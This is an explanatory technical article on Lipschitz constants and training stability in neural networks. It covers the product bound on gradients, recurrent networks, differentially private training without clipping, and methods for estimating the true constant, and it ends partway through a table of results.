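# Lipschitz constants and the stability of neural network training

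## What is a Lipschitz constant, and what counts as unstable training?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 5, moving the input by one unit moves the output by at most five. Neural network researchers use it to measure how much a small change to the input can alter a network's output. With some further work, it can also help explain why training sometimes breaks down. The training algorithm multiplies together the derivatives of the network's layers, and the layers' Lipschitz constants limit the size of those derivatives.

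### Networks and how they train

A neural network is a function that consists of simpler functions, its layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), transforms it and passes the result to the next layer. Most layers contain weights, adjustable numbers whose values training has to find. A loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some examples, and the gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the loss and working backwards, multiplying by the derivative of each layer on the way. Gradient descent then moves the weights a little way against the gradient:

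new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate, or step size, sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times, usually on a new batch of examples.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector, the bias. A nonlinear activation function then transforms the result. ReLU, a very common one, replaces every negative entry with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without nonlinear functions between them, a stack of linear layers would amount to a single linear layer. A residual connection adds a layer's input back to its output, giving x + f(x). A normalisation layer rescales its input to a standard size. Batch normalisation does this for each feature across a batch of examples, and layer normalisation does it across the features of one example.

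Attention mixes information between the positions of a sequence, such as the words of a sentence. It computes three vectors for each position (a query, a key and a value) and scores each position's query against every key. The softmax function turns these scores, called attention logits, into positive weights that sum to one, and the output for each position is the weighted average of the values. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alternates attention blocks with feed-forward blocks, which are pairs of linear layers with an activation function between them.

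### The definition

K is the Lipschitz constant of f when it is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y in the domain, the set of allowed inputs. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a vector; unless a text says otherwise this is ordinary Euclidean length. Any number larger than K satisfies the inequality too, so a "K-Lipschitz" function is one whose constant is K or less.

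The function f(x) = 3x has Lipschitz constant 3, because its outputs are always three times as far apart as its inputs. For f(x) = x², the constant depends on the domain. Since x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y), the output changes |x + y| times as much as the input. Between −5 and 5, that factor can get arbitrarily close to 10 but never exceeds it, so the constant is 10. On the whole real line the factor is unbounded, so the function has no Lipschitz constant.

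The bias of a linear layer cancels in the difference between two outputs, so the Lipschitz constant depends only on the matrix. It is the matrix's largest singular value, or spectral norm, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). Qi, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant*, describe the same number as the largest absolute eigenvalue, which is correct for symmetric matrices but not in general. For example, the only eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) is 1, but the matrix stretches vectors in one direction by a factor of about 1.62. The constant also depends on the norm. If we measure vectors by their largest absolute entry instead of their length, the same matrix has constant 2, the largest sum of absolute values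 along any row.

Activation functions have small Lipschitz constants. Luo and colleagues give 1 for ReLU, about 1.13 for GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax. Earlier papers had reported 1 for both the sigmoid and softmax, which is a valid but loose upper bound.

### From pairs of inputs to derivatives

Derivatives let us test whether a network f is K-Lipschitz without checking every pair of inputs, which would be impossible. The Jacobian of f at a point is the matrix of its first derivatives there, where the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. Garrigos and Gower (2023) prove in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* that a differentiable function is K-Lipschitz exactly when the norm of its Jacobian never exceeds K. With Euclidean lengths, that norm is the spectral norm.

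The Lipschitz constant of f is the supremum of the spectral norm of its Jacobian J over the domain, meaning the largest value that the norm takes or approaches. If f is K-Lipschitz, moving the input a small distance t in a direction v of length 1 moves the output by at most Kt. Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives ‖Jv‖ ≤ K, so J stretches no direction by more than a factor of K. Conversely, if J never stretches any vector by more than a factor of K, then as the input moves in a straight line from x to y, the output moves at most K times as fast, so it moves at most K‖x − y‖ in total.

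The second half of the argument requires the domain to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result can fail on a domain that isn't convex. For example, suppose a function equals 0 between 0 and 1, equals 1 between 2 and 3, and is undefined elsewhere. Its derivative is zero at every point in its domain, but its Lipschitz constant is 1 because the inputs 1 and 2 give the outputs 0 and 1.

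ReLU has no derivative at zero, where it has a corner, but the formula still holds if we leave out points like this. Rademacher's theorem guarantees that a locally Lipschitz function has a derivative everywhere except on a set of zero volume. *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (2025) applies this theorem to networks that steer machines.

A local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity for inputs in a given region or near a given point. If a function's derivative is continuous, the function has a finite local constant on every closed ball, because the size of the derivative reaches a maximum there. It may not have a finite global constant; x², for example, does not. Qi and colleagues wrongly state that every continuously differentiable function is Lipschitz continuous, though a few lines later they correctly give the squared length of a vector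 as a function whose constant is infinite. The difference between local and global constants matters for networks because the weights of one layer multiply the weights of the next, and these products grow the way x² does.

### Three constants that share a name

"The Lipschitz constant of a network" can refer to different quantities. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) defines two of them. The input Lipschitz constant fixes the weights and compares the outputs for two inputs. It governs the worst-case effect of disturbed data. The parameter Lipschitz constant fixes the input and compares the outputs under two settings of the weights, treating each setting as one long vector so that the distance between them can be measured. It governs how sharply the output, and therefore the loss, can change as training updates the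 weights.

Most of the older work concerns Lipschitz constants with respect to a network's inputs. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (2023) presents a method for training with privacy guarantees that needs a bound on the gradient with respect to the weights. It describes the input case as well explored in earlier research, but the weight case as a gap.

The remaining quantity is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. Garrigos and Gower call a function L-smooth when its gradient is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the weights by one unit changes the gradient by at most L. This limits the function's curvature but not its slope. If the function has second derivatives, no eigenvalue of its Hessian, the matrix of those derivatives, exceeds L in absolute value. Experimenters measure a local version called sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian at the current weights. Curvature determines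 how large the learning rate can be before gradient descent becomes unstable.

A function can have either constant without the other:

| Function | Lipschitz constant (limits slope) | Smoothness constant (limits curvature) |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 | 0 |
| x² between −5 and 5 | 10 | 2 |
| x² on the whole line | none | 2 |
| \|x\| | 1 | none: the slope jumps at zero |

The last row matters for neural networks because ReLU has the same sort of corner. Soleymani and colleagues note that training objectives are typically nonsmooth for this reason, among others. Strictly speaking, a theorem that assumes L-smoothness therefore does not apply to such a network everywhere.

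A network with a single weight shows how much the three constants can differ. If the weight is w = 3, the input is x = 10 and the output is wx, the input constant is 3, the size of the weight, and the parameter constant is 10, the size of the input. With the squared-error loss ½(wx − y)², where y is the correct answer, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is x², so the smoothness constant is 100. Shrinking the weight to 0.3 reduces the input constant tenfold and leaves the other two unchanged. If a second weight is added, so that the output is w₂w₁x, the derivative with respect to w₁ is w₂x, which grows with w₂, so there is no finite parameter constant unless the weights are bounded. A method that limits one of these constants may or may not affect the others, so a paper that reports "the Lipschitz constant" without specifying which one omits important information.

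### Three kinds of trouble

Engineers usually notice that training has gone wrong by looking at the loss. A loss spike is a sudden rise in training loss from which the run may or may not recover. A run diverges when it does not recover from a rise in loss or a numerical overflow. Spikes and divergence can each have several causes, and people often call all of them "exploding gradients". In the blog post *Myths about exploding gradients*, McGreivy distinguishes between gradients that grow between layers, gradients that grow between training steps, floating-point failures, and gradients that are merely large.

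In the strict sense, exploding gradients are gradients that grow from layer to layer within a single backward pass, before any weight is updated. If each of 50 layers enlarges the backward signal by 10%, the signal is about 117 times larger after passing through all of them. If each layer shrinks it by 10%, only about 0.5% of the signal remains, and the gradient is said to vanish.

Gradients can grow from one training step to the next even when there are no layers. If gradient descent on x², whose gradient is 2x, starts at x = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the next values are 0.8 and 0.64, and they keep shrinking towards the minimum at zero. With a learning rate of 1.1, the next values are −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, which move further from the minimum, and the size of the gradient grows by a fifth at every step.

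McGreivy measured gradients in a small network with five layers of 64 ReLU units, using a batch of handwritten digits as input and random initial weights at five scales, from a hundredth of the usual setting to a hundred times it. At every scale, the gradients of the weight matrices were about the same size in all layers, but the gradients of the biases exploded when the initial weights were too large and vanished when they were too small. This is because a weight's gradient is the product of the signal coming backwards from the loss and the activation (the layer's incoming value) coming forwards from the input. Oversized weights inflate the backward signal most in the early layers and the activations most in the late ones, and these effects cancel in the weight gradients. A bias's gradient doesn't include the activation, so the growth in the backward signal isn't cancelled.

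McGreivy then removed the biases and trained the network. Gradients no longer exploded or vanished across layers, but runs that started from very small weights still became unstable, except at very low learning rates, because their gradients grew from step to step. The task was easy and the architecture simple, and McGreivy acknowledges that transformers differ in important ways. Still, the result shows that training can become unstable without gradients growing across layers. Engineers use gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient that exceeds a set size, against both growth across layers and growth from step to step.

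Overflow occurs when a value exceeds the largest number its format can store. For FP16, a 16-bit format, that limit is 65,504. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) reports that a single larger value anywhere in the network becomes infinite and ruins the forecast. The five weather models in that study stayed well below the limit, with largest values between 120 and 1,733. BF16 also uses 16 bits but devotes more of them to range, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its limit as about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A signal that starts at 1 and doubles at every layer would pass the FP16 limit at the sixteenth layer and the BF16 limit only at the 128th. According to *ZipCCL* (2026), BF16 is now the most common format in language-model training, so overflow is less often the first symptom of instability than it used to be.

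Where FP16 is still used, overflow alone can end a run. *Orion* (2026) reports on training with Apple's Neural Engine, a chip that computes in FP16. Large activations overflowed to infinity and passed through softmax, making the loss NaN ("not a number"). This was one of three interacting bugs that made every run fail after its first step. Clamping the activations to the permitted range fixed this bug without changing the learning rate or the architecture.

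An infinite gradient can also appear when training is stable. FP16 rounds the smallest gradients to zero, so training software multiplies the loss by a large factor before backpropagation and divides the gradients by it afterwards. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) describes the automatic version, which raises the factor as long as no infinities appear and cuts it when one does. Occasional overflows are therefore routine, and they can happen even when the unscaled gradients are of ordinary size.

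## How do the Lipschitz constants of layers bound the gradient?

During backpropagation, the gradient that reaches a layer is no larger than the gradient at the network's output multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all the layers in between. The proof is short and uses only the chain rule and the link between Lipschitz constants and Jacobians.

### The backward signal

Write the network as a chain of n layers, xᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁), where x₀ is the input and xₙ the output. Let Jᵢ be the Jacobian of layer i at the input it actually receives, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to xᵢ. This gᵢ is the backward signal at layer i. The chain rule gives

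gᵢ₋₁ = Jᵢᵀ gᵢ

where the raised T means that the rows and columns of the matrix change places. Starting at the output and applying this rule layer by layer, we get

gᵢ = Jᵢ₊₁ᵀ Jᵢ₊₂ᵀ … Jₙᵀ gₙ

No matrix stretches a vector by more than its spectral norm, and swapping rows and columns leaves the spectral norm unchanged. The length of gᵢ is therefore at most the product of the Jacobians' spectral norms times the length of gₙ. The spectral norm of a layer's Jacobian never exceeds the layer's Lipschitz constant Kᵢ, so

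‖gᵢ‖ ≤ Kᵢ₊₁ Kᵢ₊₂ … Kₙ ‖gₙ‖

The product over all n layers, called the product bound, is also an upper bound on the network's input Lipschitz constant. The inequality explains why Qi and colleagues describe constraining the Lipschitz constant as a common remedy for exploding gradients.

For a linear layer followed by an activation function φ, the Jacobian is DᵢWᵢ, where Wᵢ is the weight matrix and Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of φ at each unit. If the slope never exceeds γ, the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most γ‖Wᵢ‖. For ReLU, γ is 1, so the bound is the spectral norm of Wᵢ. A residual layer x + f(x) contributes a factor of at most 1 plus the constant of f.

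The bound also depends on gₙ, the gradient at the output. For cross-entropy after a softmax, the usual loss in classification, gₙ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and its length never exceeds √2. For squared error, gₙ is the output minus the target, which has no such limit. With squared error, layers with large constants can therefore increase the bound in two ways, by enlarging the output and by enlarging the gradient as it propagates backward.

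### Constants above and below one

If each of 50 layers has a Lipschitz constant of 1.1, the backward signal can grow at most about 117-fold. It grows that much only if every layer enlarges it by the full 10%, and it may not grow at all. If each constant is 0.9, the signal must shrink to about 0.005 of its original size or less, whatever the data.

Suppose that the odd layers of a 50-layer network multiply the first coordinate by 1.1 and divide the second by 1.1, while the even layers do the reverse. Every layer has constant 1.1, so the product bound is 117. But each pair of layers cancels out, so the signal leaves the last layer at its original length. Constants above one therefore make exploding gradients possible but not certain, while constants below one rule them out. The bound is exact only if the signal reaches every layer pointing in the direction that layer stretches most, and how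 far real networks fall short of this has to be measured.

Ruling out explosion this way makes the gradient vanish in a deep network, by the same inequality. Layers that preserve length avoid both problems. Yu and Zhang (2021), in *A Lightweight and Gradient-Stable Neural Layer*, built one by reflecting the input vector in a plane and then taking the absolute value of each entry. A reflection preserves lengths, and the absolute value function has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Each layer's Jacobian is therefore orthogonal, meaning that it preserves the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound holds with equality at any depth.

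On a synthetic checkerboard pattern, a network of these layers reached 99.2% test accuracy, compared with 66.2% when Yu and Zhang replaced the absolute value with ReLU. Stable gradients can't fully explain this result, because two other activation functions that also preserve gradient length, MaxMin and GroupSort, reached only 77.6% and 81.4% with the same reflections.

### Recurrent networks

Researchers first studied this product in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and feed their state back in at each step. Unrolled in time, a recurrent network is a deep network with one layer per step and the same weights in every layer. A sequence of 100 steps gives 100 layers, while ordinary networks at the time had only a few.

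Hochreiter's diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (1991), traced how errors flow backwards through dynamic neural networks. The influence of one weight on the output depends on a product of other weights and activation slopes, which grows or shrinks exponentially with the number of factors. A large product makes each update change the weight so much that training can hardly find the right value, while a small product leaves the weight almost unchanged. In one of the simplest examples, two linear units that feed each other through fixed weights become unstable when the product of the two weights exceeds one in absolute value. Hochreiter also reports that when part of a network was frozen, the other weights often grew until they caused floating-point overflow, and that a very small learning rate only delayed this.

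A later article in English, Hochreiter's *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, puts the analysis in terms of norms. In a network of N units, an error that travels back q steps from one unit to another changes by a factor of at most

N (γ‖W‖)^q

which is the product bound with the same layer repeated q times. With the logistic sigmoid, for which γ is 1/4, the quantity in brackets is below one if every weight is below 4/N in absolute value, and the error must then decay exponentially. For a network of 100 units, that means weights below 0.04.

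Hochreiter calls this a "best case" upper bound. The error flow reaches it only if the slopes are at their maximum at every step and the contributions along all the paths between the two units have the same sign. Larger weights don't necessarily increase the error flow, because they push sigmoid units into the flat parts of their curve, where the slopes are close to zero.

In practice, vanishing gradients greatly limited what recurrent networks could learn. In one task, the network had to use the first symbol of a sequence to predict the last. A standard gradient method called real-time recurrent learning succeeded in up to 78% of trials with a delay of four steps, and in none with a delay of ten. Ordinary backpropagation through time failed at a delay of 100 even after five million training sequences. Long short-term memory, an architecture with special units through which the error flows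 back at constant size, succeeded in every trial at that delay after about 5,000 sequences.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed that gradients vanish partly because the task requires storing information reliably. To store a bit this way, a network's state must settle near a stable value and return there after small disturbances. The map from one state to the next must therefore shrink differences around that value, so its Jacobian must have norm below one there. The backward signal passes through the same Jacobians, so it also shrinks, and almost no gradient reaches distant inputs. Without this shrinkage, small disturbances could easily change the stored value.

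Bengio and colleagues tested a single unit, xₜ = tanh(w xₜ₋₁ + hₜ), where hₜ is the input at step t. If w is above 1, the unit has two stable states and can store one bit. In one setting, w was 1.25, which is also the map's Lipschitz constant, so the bound allows the gradient to grow about 87-fold over 20 steps. But the stable states are near 0.71 and −0.71, where tanh is flatter and the map's slope is only about 0.62. A gradient passed back through 20 steps in either state shrinks to about 0.00007 of its original size. They trained the early inputs to set the bit, and found it extremely difficult to make training converge on long sequences.

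The best-known form of the condition comes from Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*. Their network updates its state by

xₜ = W σ(xₜ₋₁) + input and bias terms

where σ is the activation function and its slope never exceeds γ. The Jacobian of one step is W multiplied by a diagonal matrix of slopes, so its norm is at most γ times the largest singular value of W. If that singular value is below 1/γ, gradients from distant steps must vanish. For gradients to explode, it must therefore exceed 1/γ, which is 1 for tanh and 4 for the sigmoid. The condition is necessary but not sufficient: the single unit with w = 1.25 meets it, and its gradients vanish.

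In a 2012 preprint of the same work, Pascanu and colleagues stated the condition with the largest eigenvalue instead, although their proof used the matrix norm. The published version corrected this, and *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the corrected form. The eigenvalue version is false for nonlinear networks. For example, with two ReLU units and a matrix W with rows (2, 2) and (−2, −2), both eigenvalues are zero, so the preprint's condition would predict vanishing gradients. But starting from the state (1, −1), ReLU sets the negative entry to zero at each step, and the next states are (2, −2) and (4, −4). Both the state and the backward signal double at every step. The largest singular value of W is 4, so the corrected condition does not rule out exploding gradients.

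Keeping W small enough prevents the gradient from exploding. Pascanu and colleagues discuss penalties on the recurrent weights that do this, but object that any information placed in the network then dies out exponentially, so the network can't learn long-term memory. They propose clipping the gradient instead.

They started from a linear unit with no input, for which xₜ = x₀wᵗ. The first derivative with respect to w is t x₀wᵗ⁻¹ and the second is t(t − 1) x₀wᵗ⁻². With x₀ = 1, w = 1.1 and t = 50, these are about 5,300 and 238,000. The slope and curvature explode together, so they expected the loss surface to have steep walls. An ordinary gradient step at such a wall can move the weights far away, while a clipped step keeps them nearby.

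### From activations to weights

So far the bound covers gradients with respect to activations, but training updates weights. Let δᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, the value that enters layer i's activation function. It equals Dᵢgᵢ, so it is at most γ times as long as gᵢ. The gradients that training uses are then

gradient for bᵢ = δᵢ

gradient for Wᵢ = δᵢ xᵢ₋₁ᵀ

The second line describes a matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the jth entry of δᵢ times the kth entry of the incoming activation xᵢ₋₁. Its norm is exactly ‖δᵢ‖ ‖xᵢ₋₁‖.

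The layers after i limit ‖δᵢ‖, and the layers before i limit ‖xᵢ₋₁‖. Suppose every layer maps zero to zero, as ReLU layers without biases do. Comparing the input x₀ with an input of zero, the definition of the Lipschitz constant gives ‖xᵢ₋₁‖ ≤ K₁ … Kᵢ₋₁ ‖x₀‖. Putting the two parts together,

‖gradient for Wᵢ‖ ≤ γ (K₁ … Kᵢ₋₁)(Kᵢ₊₁ … Kₙ) ‖x₀‖ ‖gₙ‖

The product contains the constant of every layer except layer i. Biases add further terms, since they can make activations large even when the input is small. The gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients for its examples, so its norm is never larger than the largest of theirs. A bound that holds for every example therefore holds for the batch.

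Leaving out the factor ‖gₙ‖ gives a bound on how fast the network's output changes with Wᵢ, which relates the parameter constant to the input constant. If all n layers have constant K or less, the input constant is at most Kⁿ. The parameter constant for all the weight matrices together is at most √n γKⁿ⁻¹‖x₀‖, as long as training keeps the weights within the range for which K holds. The single-weight network with output wx is the case n = 1. Its parameter constant is the size of x, so shrinking the weight had no effect on it, but in a deep network smaller weights reduce both bounds.

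When all layers have the same Lipschitz constant, the bound on the weight gradient is the same for every layer. The gradients in McGreivy's five-layer ReLU network followed this pattern. With a gain of 10, meaning initial weights ten times the usual size, the backward signal at the first layer has passed through four oversized matrices and is about 10,000 times larger than usual. At the last layer, the incoming activation is larger by the same factor. The weight gradients in both layers are therefore about 10,000 times larger than usual, while the bias gradients grow about 10,000-fold from the last layer to the first.

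The gradients are equal because random matrices of the same scale multiply a typical signal by about the same factor at every layer. We could not have predicted this from the bound alone, because gradients of very different sizes can have the same upper limit.

In another experiment, without biases, McGreivy divided the network's outputs by the gain raised to the number of layers, which undid the accumulated growth just before the loss. The training curves for all five gains were then identical. In this network, activations that grew or shrank from layer to layer did not harm training as long as the outputs passed to the loss were of a normal size.

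The cancellation depends on activations being able to grow. McGreivy repeated the measurement at initialisation with ten layers and four activation functions. With tanh, weight gradients exploded at gains above 1, contrary to the common textbook claim that tanh makes gradients vanish. Tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1, so activations can't grow to offset the backward signal. At gains below 1, tanh is close to linear and the cancellation returned. With the sigmoid, gradients vanished at gains below about 10 and exploded above that.

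These results are consistent with Hochreiter's observation that large weights saturate the units and flatten their slopes. Hochreiter considered a single connection with a fixed input activation. If its weight grows without limit, the slope falls to zero faster than the weight rises. In a wide layer with random weights, however, the inputs to the units are spread around zero, so some units always stay in the steep part of the curve. If the gain is g, roughly one unit in g stays there, but each of these multiplies the squared signal by about g², so the squared length of the backward signal still grows by a factor of about g per layer.

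### Guaranteed limits for private training

Most training methods can tolerate a loose bound because they don't depend on it directly, but differentially private training needs a bound that is certain to hold. A training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if adding or removing one example raises the probability of any set of results by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The usual method adds random noise to every gradient, in proportion to the most that a single example could change it. Since that amount is normally unknown, the standard algorithm, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a chosen maximum length. Clipping takes extra time and memory, and it biases the direction of the average gradient.

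*DP-SGD Without Clipping*, by Béthune, Massena and colleagues, calculates the limit instead. Its algorithm resembles backpropagation but passes single numbers between layers where backpropagation passes vectors:

1. Going forwards from a known limit on the length of the inputs, calculate the greatest length that each layer's output can have.
2. At the output, start with the Lipschitz constant of the loss divided by the batch size.
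3. Going backwards, multiply the current number by the most that the layer's output can change per unit change in its weights. For a linear layer, this depends on the greatest length of its input. The result is the limit on that layer's gradient.
4. Multiply the current number by the layer's input Lipschitz constant and move to the layer before.

Each training step adds noise in proportion to these limits, updates the weights, and projects them back into the set where the constants hold.

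For example, suppose a network has ReLU layers without biases, weight matrices with spectral norm at most 1, inputs of length at most 1, a loss with Lipschitz constant √2 and batches of 100. The limit for every layer is then √2/100, or about 0.014. If the spectral norms could reach 1.1 and the network had 50 layers, every limit would be 1.1⁴⁹, or about 107, times larger, and so would the noise. The actual gradients might be no larger than before, and the noise would then be much larger than the gradients.

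The paper proves a general version of this for networks in which every layer has the same constant K. If K is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth and becomes useless. If K is less than 1, the output hardly depends on the input and training is nearly impossible. If K is exactly 1 and the layers have no biases, the bound on the whole gradient grows only with the square root of the depth. The actual gradients may still be far below this bound, so the method works best with layers whose Jacobians are orthogonal or nearly orthogonal.

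Béthune and colleagues compared the method with ordinary DP-SGD on nine tabular datasets, scoring how well each model ranked examples of one class above the other (100 is perfect). Their method scored higher on two datasets, tied on one, trailed by a point or less on five, and trailed by 7.8 points on the last. It also ran faster and used less memory on image data, because the resources needed to project the weights don't depend on the batch size.

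The gradient bounds stay fixed during training, while the actual gradients tend to shrink as the loss falls, so the noise gradually grows relative to the signal. To counter this, the paper's method clips the gradient at the network's outputs, a much smaller array than the weight gradients that DP-SGD clips. The paper's guarantee also restricts the choice of architecture, since the best-performing networks with orthogonal Jacobians differ considerably from standard convolutional ones.

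## How far is the bound from a network's real sensitivity?

The product bound usually overstates a network's input Lipschitz constant, mainly because successive layers rarely stretch the same directions. The excess tends to grow with depth. The bound may be five times too large for small networks, and it was about forty orders of magnitude too large for one 50-layer image classifier.

### Why the product overstates

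The product bound is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. This is unlikely by chance, since two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03.

We can calculate the gap for a random linear network with 50 square layers and no activation functions. Each layer is n units wide, with n very large, and every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Each weight matrix then has a spectral norm of about 2, so the product bound is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

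To find the true constant, multiply the N matrices together first. In the limit of large n, the average of the kth powers of the product's squared singular values is a Fuss–Catalan number, ((N+1)k choose k) / (Nk + 1). When k is large, the biggest singular value dominates this average, so the kth root of the number approaches its square. This gives

largest singular value ≈ √((N+1)^(N+1) / N^N)

For N = 1, the formula gives 2, which matches the norm of a single layer. For N = 50, it gives about 12. The true constant grows roughly with the square root of the depth, while the product bound doubles with every layer.

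Most vectors are stretched less than 12-fold. Each entry of Wx is a sum of n independent terms, and the average squared length of Wx equals the squared length of x. In very wide layers, the squared length stays close to this average, so a typical vector leaves all 50 layers with about its original length.

Activation functions complicate the alignment condition because their slopes multiply the signal between one matrix and the next. ReLU can turn a signal somewhat by switching off some of its coordinates. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) calculates how closely this can align the signal with the direction the next matrix amplifies most, when the two directions are random and the layer is wide. The best choice of slopes keeps the coordinates where the two vectors have the same sign and removes the rest, which leaves a component of 1/π along the required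 direction. If each matrix also has one singular value far larger than its others, the product bound is too high by a factor of about π per activation layer, or about 97 for five linear layers with four activation layers between them. Trained matrices may not meet these conditions, since their directions are not independent and their second singular values may be nearly as large as the first.

### Computing the constant

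A ReLU network's Jacobian depends only on which units are on, so one could try every on–off pattern and take the largest norm. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the number of patterns doubles with each added unit. The search gives only an upper bound, because some patterns may not occur for any input.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that no efficient general method can compute the Lipschitz constant exactly, unless P = NP. Even for two linear layers with ReLU between them, deciding whether the constant is below a given number is NP-hard. Their proof converts a known hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, into a question about such a network. Luo and colleagues report that approximating the constant is also hard in general, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption than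 P ≠ NP.

The product bound requires only the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate this norm, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector settles on the direction that the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so a product computed from too few iterations may not be a true upper bound.

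Scaman and Virmaux's method, SeqLip, accounts for some of the misalignment by taking the layers in neighbouring pairs and looking for the worst possible slopes between them. They tested it on small ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. With so few inputs, a grid search comes close to the true constant.

| Linear layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Product bound ÷ grid search |
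|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

For AlexNet, an early image classifier, SeqLip lowered the estimate from 36 million to 5.5 million. In large layers, though, it searches for the worst slopes by gradient ascent and may miss them, so its estimate could fall below the true Lipschitz constant.

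Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, obtain a guaranteed bound from a single fact about each activation function, the range of its slopes. The two-unit network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But both of its weight matrices have norm √2, so the product bound is 2.

Suppose the input changes by d and the outputs of the two units change by a and b. Since the slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1, a² ≤ ad and b² ≤ −bd. Adding these inequalities and rearranging gives

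(a + b)² ≤ 2(a − b)d − (a − b)² ≤ d²

The last step holds because d² − 2(a − b)d + (a − b)² is a square and can't be negative. The output changes by a + b, so it never changes by more than the input does, and the bound of 1 is exact.

In a larger network, the inequalities need different weights when they are added. The method, LipSDP, finds the best weights by semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation in which a matrix must have no positive eigenvalues. It can use one weight per unit, or one per layer, which takes less computation but gives a looser bound. A more detailed version adds a weight for every pair of units, and Fazlyab and colleagues reported that its results almost coincided with a simple lower bound. But *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes that researchers later found counterexamples to this version. Its results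 are therefore not guaranteed upper bounds, unlike those of the version with one weight per unit.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls LipSDP's bounds the tightest available in polynomial time, but reports that methods of this family scale much worse than the product bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) speeds up the calculation by splitting the network into parts, and tightens the bound by considering only inputs in a given region. When the region is small enough, the bound approaches the norm of the exact Jacobian there.

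The simplest alternative is to calculate the Jacobian at many sampled inputs and take the largest norm. This gives a lower bound, since the norm may be larger at an input outside the sample. Luo and colleagues describe a method called CLEVER, which estimates the maximum by fitting a statistical distribution to the sampled values, but this provides no guarantee either. For studying training, however, sampling has an advantage over a global bound. Backpropagation uses the Jacobians at the training examples, so an input with a large Jacobian norm doesn't affect the gradients if it never appears in the data.

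### Trapping the constant in trained networks

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bounded the true Lipschitz constant with the two methods that need the least computation. They used the largest Jacobian norm on the training data as a lower bound and the product of the layer constants as an upper bound.

In one example, they could also estimate the true Lipschitz constant. They trained a ReLU network with two inputs to separate 45 points into three classes, then calculated its Jacobian at a million points across the domain. The lower bound was 136, the estimate from the million points was 144, and the product bound was 389. The lower bound came close to the estimate because the network was most sensitive near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lay close to them.

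The gap was far larger for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. The product bound was about 10²⁷ before training, and the gap between the bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude during training. For one trained transformer, a comparable upper bound is about 10²⁶⁴.

The two bounds are too far apart to give a good estimate of the true constant, so Khromov and Singh looked for more sensitive inputs than those used to compute the lower bound. With a smaller classifier, ResNet18, they took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and averaged them in pairs to make new inputs. The distribution of norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. Using a random 200,000 images instead of the full training set lowered the estimate by about 10%. In tests on smaller networks, adversarial inputs (inputs altered to cause mistakes) raised the lower bound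 slightly in some cases and reduced it in others. These results suggest that the lower bound is close to the largest sensitivity on or near the data, but they can't rule out much greater sensitivity elsewhere.

Both bounds rose during training. The table gives the growth for networks with one hidden layer, trained on a small synthetic dataset called MNIST1D:

| Hidden units | Growth of lower bound | Growth of product bound |
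|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63-fold | 66-fold |
| 65,536 | 40-fold | 10-fold |

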